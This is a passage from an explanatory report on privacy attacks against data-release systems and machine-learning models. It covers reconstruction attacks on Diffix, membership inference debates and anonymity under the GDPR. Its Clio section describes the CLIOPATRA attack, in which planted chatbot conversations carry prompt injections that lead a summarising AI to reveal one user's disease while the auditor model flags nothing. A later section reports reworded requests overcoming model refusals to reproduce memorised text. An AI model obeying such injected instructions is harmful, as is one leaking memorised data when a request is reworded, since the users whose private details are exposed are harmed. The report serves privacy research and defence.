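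The census attack worked because the Bureau published many accurate figures about the same people. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved in 2003 that this exposes the underlying data in general. The problem is worse when analysts can write their own questions, as they could with Diffix. Aircloak offered Diffix as an alternative to differential privacy, with no privacy budget to limit the number of questions.

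Diffix adds a little random noise to each answer and withholds answers that cover very few people. Suppose 40 patients in a hospital database have depression and Diffix answers 42. If it drew fresh noise every time, an analyst could ask 100 times and average the answers to get close to 40. Diffix therefore uses sticky noise, which stays the same when a question is repeated.

An analyst can get round simple sticky noise by splitting the question. The numbers of men and women with depression add up to the same total as the numbers of patients under and over 50 with depression, but each pair has different noise. After enough splits, the average of the totals is close to the true count. To prevent this, Diffix adds noise in layers. Some layers depend on the wording of each condition, such as "has depression", and others depend on which patients the question matches. The "has depression" layer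 is the same in every split, so averaging can't remove it. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) confirms that this design defeats an averaging attack that its authors developed against another system.

### The attacks on Diffix

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak ran a public bounty with prizes of up to $5,000. Attackers received access to five datasets through Diffix, documentation of its design, and complete copies of the data to check their results against.

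Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim entered with an attack based on the 2003 theory, described in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018). The attack needs the number of people with a secret attribute in many random groups. Diffix didn't let analysts pick random groups, but it did allow mathematical functions in a question. Cohen and Nissim applied such functions to each client's ID number to select clients almost at random. Diffix's noise grows with the number of conditions in a question, and it stayed small because the attack needed only a few conditions per question.

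An attacker who asks enough questions can recover secret values from noisy answers. Suppose each of 100 patients has a secret value of 0 or 1, and the system's answers have a typical error of 2. Each answer gives the attacker one equation about those values. With 1,000 questions about random halves of the group, the attacker can estimate each value to within about 0.13, and rounding then gives the right value for practically every patient. Cohen and Nissim recovered their target attribute from Diffix with perfect accuracy, and Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible result.

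*When the signal is in the noise* (2018), by Andrea Gadotti and colleagues, describes a different weakness. Some of the noise depends on which patients a question matches, so the noise carries information about them. The attacker asks two questions that differ only in whether they could include the target. If the target doesn't have the secret attribute, both questions match the same patients and much of the noise is identical. If the target does have it, the two groups differ by one person, and the noise differs too.

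Their first attack compared the two answers statistically and was right 89.4% of the time on a synthetic dataset favourable to it. The second, the cloning attack, repeats the pair of questions with dummy conditions that change the noise but not the patients. If the gap between the two answers stays the same, the target lacks the attribute. On four real datasets, this attack could be applied to at least 93% of people and was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 questions per person. A version limited to 32 questions per person could be applied to 55.4% of people and was right 91.7% of the time.

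Cohen and Nissim's attack recovers a whole column of the database at once but depends on mathematical functions, so Aircloak blocked it by restricting which functions analysts could use. The cloning attack doesn't need those functions, but the attacker must already know enough about the target to single them out. A third attack, on location data, took about 32,000 queries to detect one person's presence.

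A later version, *Diffix Elm* (2022), removed the analyst's ability to choose which people a count includes. This is a better repair than blocking particular functions, because the whole family of reconstruction attacks depends on that ability. It also makes the system less flexible for analysts. The developers tested Diffix Elm with a variant of the attack that Cohen and Nissim had used, but they chose and ran the test themselves.

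### What the bounty showed

The successful entry proved that the version of Diffix offered in 2018 was unsafe, however many other entries failed. It did not show whether the repaired versions were safe.

If nobody had won the bounty, that would have been better evidence for Diffix than the developers' own tests, because outside experts had five months, full documentation and the raw data. It still would not have shown that Diffix was secure. Gadotti and colleagues published the cloning attack in July 2018, two months after the bounty closed, and it worked against nearly everyone in four datasets. The $5,000 prize was also small for the weeks of expert work that such an attack can take, so a lack of winners might have meant only that few capable people tried.

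## Deployed AI systems: Clio, the attack on it and its differentially private rivals

The census tables and Diffix both release numbers, but AI companies also want to publish written descriptions of how people use their chatbots. Chatbot conversations can contain medical histories, legal problems and passwords. Anthropic's system for producing these descriptions, Clio, layers several empirical defences. Other researchers have attacked a copy of it, and Google has built an alternative with a privacy proof.

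### How Clio works

As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), Anthropic wanted to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. The system has four stages:

1. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar answers.
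3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

A Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Four layers protect privacy. Anthropic instructs the first model to leave private details out of its answers, and gives the same instruction to the model that writes the summaries. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, an auditor model reads the finished summaries and removes any that contain private information.

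The auditor scores text from 1 to 5, and text that scores 3 or higher passes. A 1 means the text could identify a person or a very small group, a 2 means it could identify a specific organisation or community, and a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A 5 means it contains nothing identifying.

To test the layers, Anthropic ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the first model's answers. No cluster summary scored below 4. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which were harmless summaries with invented private details added.

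Tamkin and colleagues say they did not use a formal guarantee because differential privacy and k-anonymity are hard to apply to rich text. They acknowledge that private details might survive several layers if the layers fail in the same way. Anthropic is more confident when addressing users, telling them in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that extensive testing has validated that the outputs contain no identifiable private information.

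Analysts see only the cluster summaries, and the test's 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 of them, assuming about 100 conversations per cluster as Tamkin and colleagues do in their cost estimate. Finding no failures among 50 summaries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a similar pipeline by planting canaries, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted conversations directly, which Clio's are not meant to do, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters whose conversations contained them. A minimum cluster size of 25 and a filter that deletes identifiers removed them all, but the filter was bound to do well because its patterns included the canaries' format. Mehta calls the benchmark a stress test, not a proof of safety.

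### The CLIOPATRA attack

In March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz presented *CLIOPATRA*, the first attack on a system of this kind. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with the chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of possible diseases, and can read the published summaries. The attacker can also open accounts and talk to the chatbot, as anyone can.

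The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations count towards the minimum cluster size, so Clio publishes the cluster even though it contains only one real person. They also contain instructions that get Clio's models to include the target's details in the summary, a technique called prompt injection.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public conversations and 100 invented patients, whom they targeted one at a time. An attacker who ignored the summaries and guessed from the known facts was right 22% of the time. The table shows the results with four families of models running the copy.

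| Models | Success if the attacker always answers | Patients whose summary revealed a disease | Accuracy for those patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The best-known result, 65%, comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. With Claude models, the average success rate is 34%, only 12 percentage points above guessing. But the attacker knows which 17 answers to trust, and all 17 were right. As with membership inference, the average does not show that some people are completely exposed.

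The attack gets harder as the dataset grows, because the planted conversations land in the target's cluster less often. In tests with Claude models where the attacker knew five of a patient's symptoms, it exposed 26 of 100 patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8 in one of 10,000 and 2 in one of 100,000. Anthropic's real studies use even larger datasets, so the attack would probably expose a smaller share of patients.

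In a second test, the secret was an access key in a request to write software, and the attack recovered the key in 56% of cases. Each request included an instruction for the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which probably helped the key get through Clio's first stage.

### Why the auditor noticed nothing

The attack extracted a disease with confidence from 163 summaries across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7% of them the top score of 5. Replacing the auditor with a stronger Claude model made no difference.

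The auditor's rating was arguably correct on its own scale, because a summary about a man in his forties with a cough and lung cancer could describe thousands of people. But the attacker knows that every other conversation in the cluster is fake, so the summary describes one man.

An auditor that reads the output judges whether a text looks private, but a leak depends on how the procedure produced the text and whether the text would have been different without the target. The same sentence could come from 50 real patients or from one patient and 49 planted conversations, and no reader can tell which from the sentence alone. A successful attack proves that the procedure leaks, but a high score from the auditor proves nothing about the procedure. The auditor's 98% accuracy shows only that it recognises the kinds of private detail that Anthropic added to the test examples.

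Human reviewers would have the same problem. Annamalai and colleagues also built a disguised version of the attack, whose summaries looked like an unrelated, harmless request. Against Claude models, it exposed 25 of 100 patients, compared with 26 for the undisguised version.

### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. They say that Anthropic commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the general risk, and described possible remedies such as better filtering and restricted access to Clio.

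Anthropic has since given more people access to Clio's outputs. In *Enabling independent research* (2026), it announced that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only summaries and tallies, which Anthropic also published.

Before publication, Anthropic gave the summaries to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify a user. According to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

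This audit didn't test the CLIOPATRA attack, because the Imperial team worked from finished summaries and couldn't plant conversations. Anthropic considered planted conversations in its threat model, but judged that the difficulty far outweighed the reward. It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, draws a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff review the results.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors are said to routinely insert conversations in bulk. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of automated accounts, which offers some support for the second point.

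Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best argument. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still be missing 999 times out of 1,000. This strongly protects any one person, but an attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could try many targets and might succeed with a few.

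### Urania: summaries written from noisy counts

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, showed that a system can produce text summaries and still have a formal guarantee. Their system, built at Google, never shows a conversation to the model that writes the summaries:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and a program converts the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
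3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. A model writes the cluster's title and description from the most frequent keywords alone.

The ε values of the private steps add up, and the last step adds nothing to the total because it is post-processing. The keyword list has to come from public data or from a private procedure with its own ε. This design also blocks hidden instructions, because a planted conversation can add at most five words from the list to the counts, and none of its text reaches the model that writes the summary.

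Suppose the list contains 47 diseases, the attacker has filled a cluster with planted conversations, and the target's chat adds 1 to the count for kidney infection. If Urania uses ε = 5 for the counts, about four or five of the other 46 diseases will have a noisy count of 2 or more by chance, so the attacker can't tell which disease came from the target's chat.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on public chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The total ε includes the privacy budget spent on the keyword list and the cluster sizes.

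| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Most topics disappear before the privacy guarantee becomes meaningful. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering algorithm.

A model acting as judge still preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio-like system's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, since the judge gave each system an average score below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately. In one example, where a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

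The developers' leakage test was also weak. It measured whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive conversation was among 100. The AUC was 0.58 for the Clio-like system and 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21. With only 100 runs of each kind, chance can shift an AUC by about 0.04, so the test barely separates the two systems. It also made the Clio-like system look almost safe, which the later attack on Clio contradicts.

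### What protection remains at ε = 25

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list contained the possible diseases. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models. At ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test.

At ε = 25, the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, so the proven bound is too weak to account for the attack's poor performance, as with heuristic DP-SGD. An attack designed for Urania's noisy counts might do better.

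The guarantee also covers one conversation, not one user, so it is weaker for someone who discusses an illness in several.

### Private designs from late 2026

Two newer systems restrict topic discovery more than Urania does. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that fixes a list of concepts before it processes any private record. Each record contributes a limited weight, spread over a few concepts. The system adds noise to the totals, and a model writes the report from them. The system can also cap each user's total weight, so the privacy guarantee can cover everything a person has written.

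On consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, the better versions kept most of the weight of the true top ten concepts, but a topic not on the list can never appear. A model acting as judge gave about the same scores to reports written from simple noisy counts of keywords or categories, so the benefit is more the user-level guarantee than better text.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. The system identifies which attributes the questions need, sorts conversations into categories, and releases a synthetic table with differential privacy. At ε = 1, a model that saw only this table correctly answered 63% of test questions about WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, compared with 6% when it was given Urania's summaries instead. The comparison favours SHIP because it was built for such questions and the reference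 answers used the same three-level categories. SHIP failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation.

Urania seems to work better on much larger datasets. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) applies it to 2.1 million real conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The total ε is at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any outcome by only about 4%. Even a user with 50 conversations has a combined ε of at most 2.

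Sampling may explain part of this. Under the formula for random batches in DP-SGD, a procedure with ε = 5 that runs on one in 4,000 conversations has an overall ε below 0.04. The questions were also fairly simple, such as how often people ask for a new background. The result still weakens the claim that useful summaries of chatbot use need an ε of 25.

### Should Clio have had a proof?

Desfontaines, in *Research highlight*, argues that people should judge privacy claims as they judge new cryptographic protocols, which nobody takes seriously unless their designers have defined the attacker and analysed the security. He accepts that differential privacy may not always be necessary, but thinks developers who call a system privacy-preserving should at least explain why they don't need a provable method. He also notes that the Clio paper doesn't discuss the idea behind CLIOPATRA, although researchers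 have known for decades that planted records defeat k-anonymity.

Desfontaines concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, probably had good internal controls and analysed only a sample. He objects that the privacy analysis relied on none of this and presented the design as safe in itself. Since August 2026, Anthropic has published a detailed threat model, which meets part of his demand. But it has also begun to publish the summaries, so his first reason no longer applies.

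The case for heuristics is strongest when the goal is to find things nobody expected. Clio showed that conversations in Japanese discuss elder care unusually often, which a system that can only count words from a fixed list might miss. Urania lost most of its topics at moderate ε. The comparison with cryptography is also imperfect, because encryption can hide a message almost completely with little overhead, whereas a useful summary has to reveal something about the data.

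This argument is strongest for internal use, where a few authorised analysts see the results and the company can investigate suspicious accounts. It is much weaker for public releases, because anyone can study them indefinitely and the company can't withdraw a summary that turns out to expose someone. A company could use a Clio-like system internally to find topics and then publish noisy counts, provided the list of topics doesn't itself reveal anything private.

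### Chatbots that refuse to recite

The chatbot itself may also have memorised personal data during training. To keep it from reproducing this data, developers often train it to refuse requests for it and run filters that check inputs and outputs.

Refusals have a poor record of keeping models from revealing memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how, in 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to produce exact passages of its training data. Training the model to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that prompts designed to make a model highly uncertain still extract memorised text from various models.

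*RECAP* (2025) measured how often models refused to reproduce passages from copyrighted books. Claude 3.7 refused 96.2% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.2%, but GPT-4.1 refused 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3 1.6%. Rewording the requests overcame the great majority of refusals. After rewording, the overlap between the models' text and the books, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for GPT-4.1, 0.47 for Claude 3.7 and 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper attributes Gemini's low figure partly to filters outside the model, which suggests that the filters worked better than refusals.

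These results show that a model's refusal is poor evidence that it hasn't memorised something. They don't show that an attacker could extract a patient's record that appears once in the training data, because famous books appear there many times.

Filters also have weaknesses. A filter that blocks only exact copies would let through a patient's history with the dates written differently. A filter that compares answers with the training data could reveal who is in it. If it blocks Mr X's record but not an invented one, the attacker learns that Mr X's record was in the training data. And if the developer lets people download the model, an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing, and the filter on the developer's server no longer checks its answers.

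## Reviews that find the attacks unrealistic, and the replies

Many of the attack experiments described so far favour the attacker, who has data from the same source as the training data and can train dozens of shadow models. Researchers at Universitat Rovira i Virgili argue that such experiments exaggerate the risk, and that developers who respond with differential privacy often give up accuracy for little benefit. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) make this case most fully in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*.

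### Five conditions for a real threat

The review covers 13 influential attacks on classifiers. Jebreel and colleagues say that a membership attack threatens privacy only if five conditions hold together:

1. **Disclosure potential.** Membership must reveal something sensitive and new. To be certain of a diagnosis, for example, an attacker needs training data that cover a whole population. Everyone in the data who matches what the attacker knows about the target must also have the same diagnosis, and that prior knowledge must be plausible.
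2. **No overfitting.** The model's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
3. **Competitive model.** The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
4. **Reliable inference.** At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, even if only 10% of the candidates are.
5. **Affordable cost.** An attack that has to train two or more extra models is too expensive.

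The original papers cover 61 pairs of attack and dataset. Only 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information had a model that wasn't overfitted, and only 12 of 50 had a competitive model. The inference was reliable in 16 of the 61 pairs, and 8 of the 13 attacks needed too many resources. No pair met every condition. One of those that came closest was an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, but the attack needed 50 extra models and identified one member.

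Jebreel and Sánchez support this with an experiment. They ran the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, on CIFAR-10 models that they had trained with increasing care to avoid overfitting:

| Training | Accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same measures, with a network pretrained on ImageNet | 97.0% | 0.5% |

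This is probably the best evidence on the sceptics' side, because leakage fell while accuracy rose. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, from the same group, training on a set of shopping records with differential privacy at ε = 2.38 cut accuracy from 87.5% to 61.2% and took three times as long. It lowered the attacker's advantage from 13.9% to 0.7%, whereas ordinary regularisation lowered it only to 4.9% but kept accuracy at 88.4%.

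### How much the conditions prove

The review is right about many of the early experiments. One attack targeted a CIFAR-100 model with 20% accuracy, while the best models reach 96%. Leakage from such a model is weak evidence of leakage from one that a hospital would use.

The finding that no pair met every condition is weaker than it sounds, partly because many of the papers left out the figures needed to check. On a dataset of Texas hospital stays, for example, LiRA caught 33.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which the review counts as reliable. But the review has no accuracy figures for the target model, so readers can't tell from it whether the model was overfitted or competitive. The attack also fails the review's computation rule because it uses at least 32 shadow models. That rule counts models regardless of their size, though a classifier for hospital stays is small and an attacker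 can use the same shadow models against every patient. The rule makes more sense for large language models, where an attacker may be unable to train even one copy.

The overfitting rule has the opposite problem, because it lets leaky models pass. The standard CIFAR-10 model in the table classified 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones correctly. That gap is only 6 points, so the model isn't overfitted by the review's rule. Yet its average error score was 71 times higher on new images than on training images, and LiRA caught 10.3% of members. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves say that accuracy gaps fail to capture this vulnerability, and recommend comparing error scores instead.

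### Base rates and the meaning of a positive result

The reliability condition is about base rates, which many attack papers ignore. They usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker may have a long list of candidates of whom few were in the training data. The share who were is the prior, p. The attack's precision is the share of flagged people who really are members:

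precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, and 1,000 of them were in a hospital's training data. An attack with a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 0.1%, the average result for CIFAR-10, flags 40 members and 9 other people, so its precision is 82%. If only 100 people on the list were in the data, the attack flags 4 members and about 10 others, so most of the people it flags were not in the data.

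The result is very different for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, which had a true positive rate of 99.9%. For a single record, the prior is the probability of membership that the attacker assumed before running the attack.

| Prior | Precision, average record | Precision, most exposed record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | 91% |

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jebreel and colleagues ask whether an attacker who picks people out of a crowd can be sure about them, and find that the attacker often cannot. Aerni and colleagues ask whether the model exposes anybody, and one person identified with a precision of 91% or 99% is enough to show that it does. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their framework for evaluating membership attacks. In "audit mode", an auditor who knows which people are members looks for the worst leakage an attack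 can find. In "attack mode", the attacker doesn't know this and has to choose settings using other data. LiRA's published results come from audit mode, so a sceptic can fairly say that they overstate what an outsider could do.

Whether an attack passes the 95% test also depends on the FPR its developers chose to report. At a prior of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, even an attack that catches every member has a precision of only 91%, so no attack can pass. At an FPR of 0.001%, catching 1.9% of members is enough. LiRA caught 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at that FPR in its original evaluation, so it would pass.

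However, an outsider would struggle to achieve such a low FPR. When Jebreel and Sánchez set LiRA's threshold using only shadow models and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, the average FPR against the carefully trained CIFAR-10 models was 0.033%. The average precision was 91% at a prior of 10% and 67% at a prior of 1%. With pretraining, it was 71% at a prior of 10%. Results varied widely between target models, and an attacker can't tell in advance which kind they face.

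An attack with low precision can still do harm. The 29% precision for the average record is poor evidence in court, but it is 29 times the attacker's starting estimate of 1%. An insurer could turn down everyone the attack flags without caring that most of them were never in the data. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that moderate precision leaves some risk and can provide targets for further investigation. They claim only that it weakens the evidence about any one person, which is sound but doesn't justify treating attacks with less than 95% precision as no threat.

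### The membership paradox

The review's most general argument, which Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox, is that membership attacks are either inconclusive or pointless. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a sample of local patients, and an attacker knows only that Mr X is a 52-year-old man from a certain town. Several men may fit that description, so even if the attacker learns that one of them was in the data, Mr X can plausibly deny that he was the one. If the data instead cover everyone in the area, Mr X can't deny being in them, but the attacker already knew that he was.

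The first half of the argument depends on the attacker knowing little about the target. In the standard membership game, the attacker has the target's whole record, and two patients rarely share every test result and admission date. The sceptics can answer that an attacker with the whole record has little left to learn. That is often true, but the attacker may still not know that the target has the condition shared by everyone in the dataset. If a model was trained only on data from HIV patients, a match reveals that Mr X has HIV, even if the data don't include every HIV patient. Jebreel and colleagues list this kind of harm, but their paradox doesn't deal with it.

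The second half shows that membership attacks are the wrong test for data that cover everyone, but not that such data are safe. Being in the 2010 census was no secret, and the dispute was about what the tables revealed about the people counted.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) raises a related objection, that membership attacks don't measure privacy loss in any meaningful way. In a typical experiment on a model trained on data from lung cancer patients, the members and non-members come from the same pool, so all of them have lung cancer. Finding out who was randomly selected for training therefore reveals nothing about anyone's health.

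This objection describes the experiment accurately but doesn't justify rejecting it. Researchers draw members and non-members from one pool so that an attacker can't succeed by detecting differences between the groups. Any success must then come from the model's response to individual records. The experiment isn't meant to measure real-world harm, which depends on who the non-members are in practice. Research on language models shows what goes wrong without this control.

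### Tests on language models that never needed the model

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model many times with and without a given text. From 2023, many instead tested their attacks on models that companies had already released. They treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members of its training data and later texts as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members.

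*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate training members from non-members with a classifier that only counts words and never uses the language model. Its AUC on WikiMIA was 0.99, mostly because the texts contained years such as 2014 and 2023. The attack published with WikiMIA had an AUC of 0.74 against one of Meta's models. One of the flawed test sets came from Meeus's own team, which had matched books by publication year. Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the books, had changed the standard text it adds to each one, and the classifier could use that change to separate the two groups.

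Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the same problem in eight test sets, where a simple method that ignored the model always beat the best published attack. On WikiMIA, the simple method caught 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the attack. Tramèr also worked with Aerni on the study that found empirical defences much leakier than their developers had reported, so this criticism comes from someone who takes privacy attacks seriously.

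When Meeus and colleagues ran the attacks on texts randomly split into members and non-members, none did significantly better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model that sees each text once among billions may retain little of it. Web text also repeats so much that a "non-member" may consist largely of passages the model has seen elsewhere, which makes membership hard to define.

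Those attacks didn't use shadow models, so they may have been too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each, and running LiRA. With realistic training, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70, so the attack clearly worked, but not well. In a test where half the candidates were members, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack scored highest against one model were members. If only one in ten candidates had been members, about 22% of the texts with such high scores would have been.

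The newest benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar figure. It uses models whose developers have published all of their training data, and matches members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. On the matched texts, a word counter had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, as intended. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and one of the simplest did as well as any. Mismatched groups shifted the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42, far more than the leakage the attacks were supposed to measure.

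Researchers disagree about whether membership leakage from a released model can be measured. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that it can't, because measuring a false positive rate requires texts that could have been in the training data but weren't, and outsiders have no way to sample them. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues are more hopeful. They treat the problem like a medical study in which doctors, not chance, decided who got the drug, and they correct for the differences between the groups. Such corrections require every text to have had some chance of being in the training data and some chance of being left out. A page about an event in 2023 had no chance of being in the training data of a model trained in 2022, so the method can't correct the bias in a test set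 like WikiMIA.

The sceptics are therefore right about most published tests on released language models, and attacks on models that see each text once do seem weak on average. But hospitals often have small datasets and go through them many times, so these results don't carry over to a hospital that trains on a few thousand records. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, studied a type of model that matches images with captions. As the training set grew, the gap between members and non-members that an attack can exploit shrank, and one attack's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.51. In theory, the gap increases with the number of passes over the data. Hayes and colleagues saw the effect of repetition in one of their language models, where the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

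### Membership as a warning of worse leaks

A common reply to the sceptics is that membership inference matters even when it does no harm itself, because it shows that a model has memorised something. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership attacks as setting a bound on the success of other attacks.

The reasoning is sound in one direction. Someone who can rebuild Mr X's record from a model, and could not have done so if the model had not been trained on it, can also tell that he was in the training data. So if no membership attack can succeed, neither can that kind of reconstruction. However, the bound on reconstruction comes from the best possible membership attack, which may do better than the one used in an experiment.

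A successful membership attack is a poor predictor of whether a language model will reproduce someone's data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified as members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest text. The researchers saw no correlation between membership scores and ease of extraction.

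Low membership scores can also be misleading, because a model may reproduce text that occurs many times in its training data even though leaving out one copy would barely change the model.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, extends the sceptical case to reconstruction. According to Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown*, the study argues that an attacker who sees only the finished model would have to try every combination of values to rebuild a record in a table, then check the guess with a membership attack, which has its own weaknesses. This argument is reasonable for classifiers but much less convincing for language models, which can produce memorised text directly. The 2026 review covers only predictive models and notes that generative ones have leaked training data.

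### Rare people and the price of protecting them

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, from the sceptics' own group, reports that the records that stay vulnerable without overfitting are often outliers, far from the typical example of their class. The review's figures are nearly all averages over whole datasets, as is the 0.5% TPR for pretrained CIFAR-10 models, so they can't show how exposed these outliers are. Tests of RelaxLoss showed that a low average can hide severe leakage about unusual records.

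Jebreel and colleagues argue that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. A loss of 26 points, as on the shopping records, would make most models useless. But developers can choose how much noise to add, and heuristic DP-SGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points, though without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Rare diseases make the choice harder for both sides, because the people most harmed by added noise resemble those most exposed to attacks without it.

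The review proposes protecting only the data that could reveal something. Hospitals would train on a sample of their patients, make sure patients who look alike have varied diagnoses, or replace unusual values with artificial ones. Jebreel and colleagues don't test whether these steps reduce leakage. Sampling doesn't protect the patients who end up in the sample. Replacing the most unusual values could also expose the next most unusual patients, just as removing exposed images from CIFAR-10 exposed others.

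The review does support the narrower conclusion that a membership attack is unlikely to reveal much about most patients if a hospital trains its classifier carefully on a large and varied set of them, and being in that set isn't sensitive. Such a hospital could reasonably refuse to give up 26 points of accuracy to prevent the attack. The same evidence doesn't show that the risk is low for a patient whose record is unusual, or for anyone in a study of a stigmatised disease. Jebreel and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators could relax their rules, unless better attacks appear. That advice relies on the failure of the attacks published so far, which is the same kind of evidence that made MemGuard and InstaHide look safe.

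## What regulators ask for and what would justify trust without a proof

European law already allows some privacy risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. A hospital that can show its model is anonymous may publish it without further duties under the GDPR. If the model isn't anonymous, it counts as personal data, like the records it was trained on.

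### When European regulators call a model anonymous

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody could identify a person in them by any means "reasonably likely to be used". The relevant factors include the cost and time that identification would take, the technology available now, and foreseeable developments. Because the test is about likelihood, it does not require perfect secrecy or a proof.

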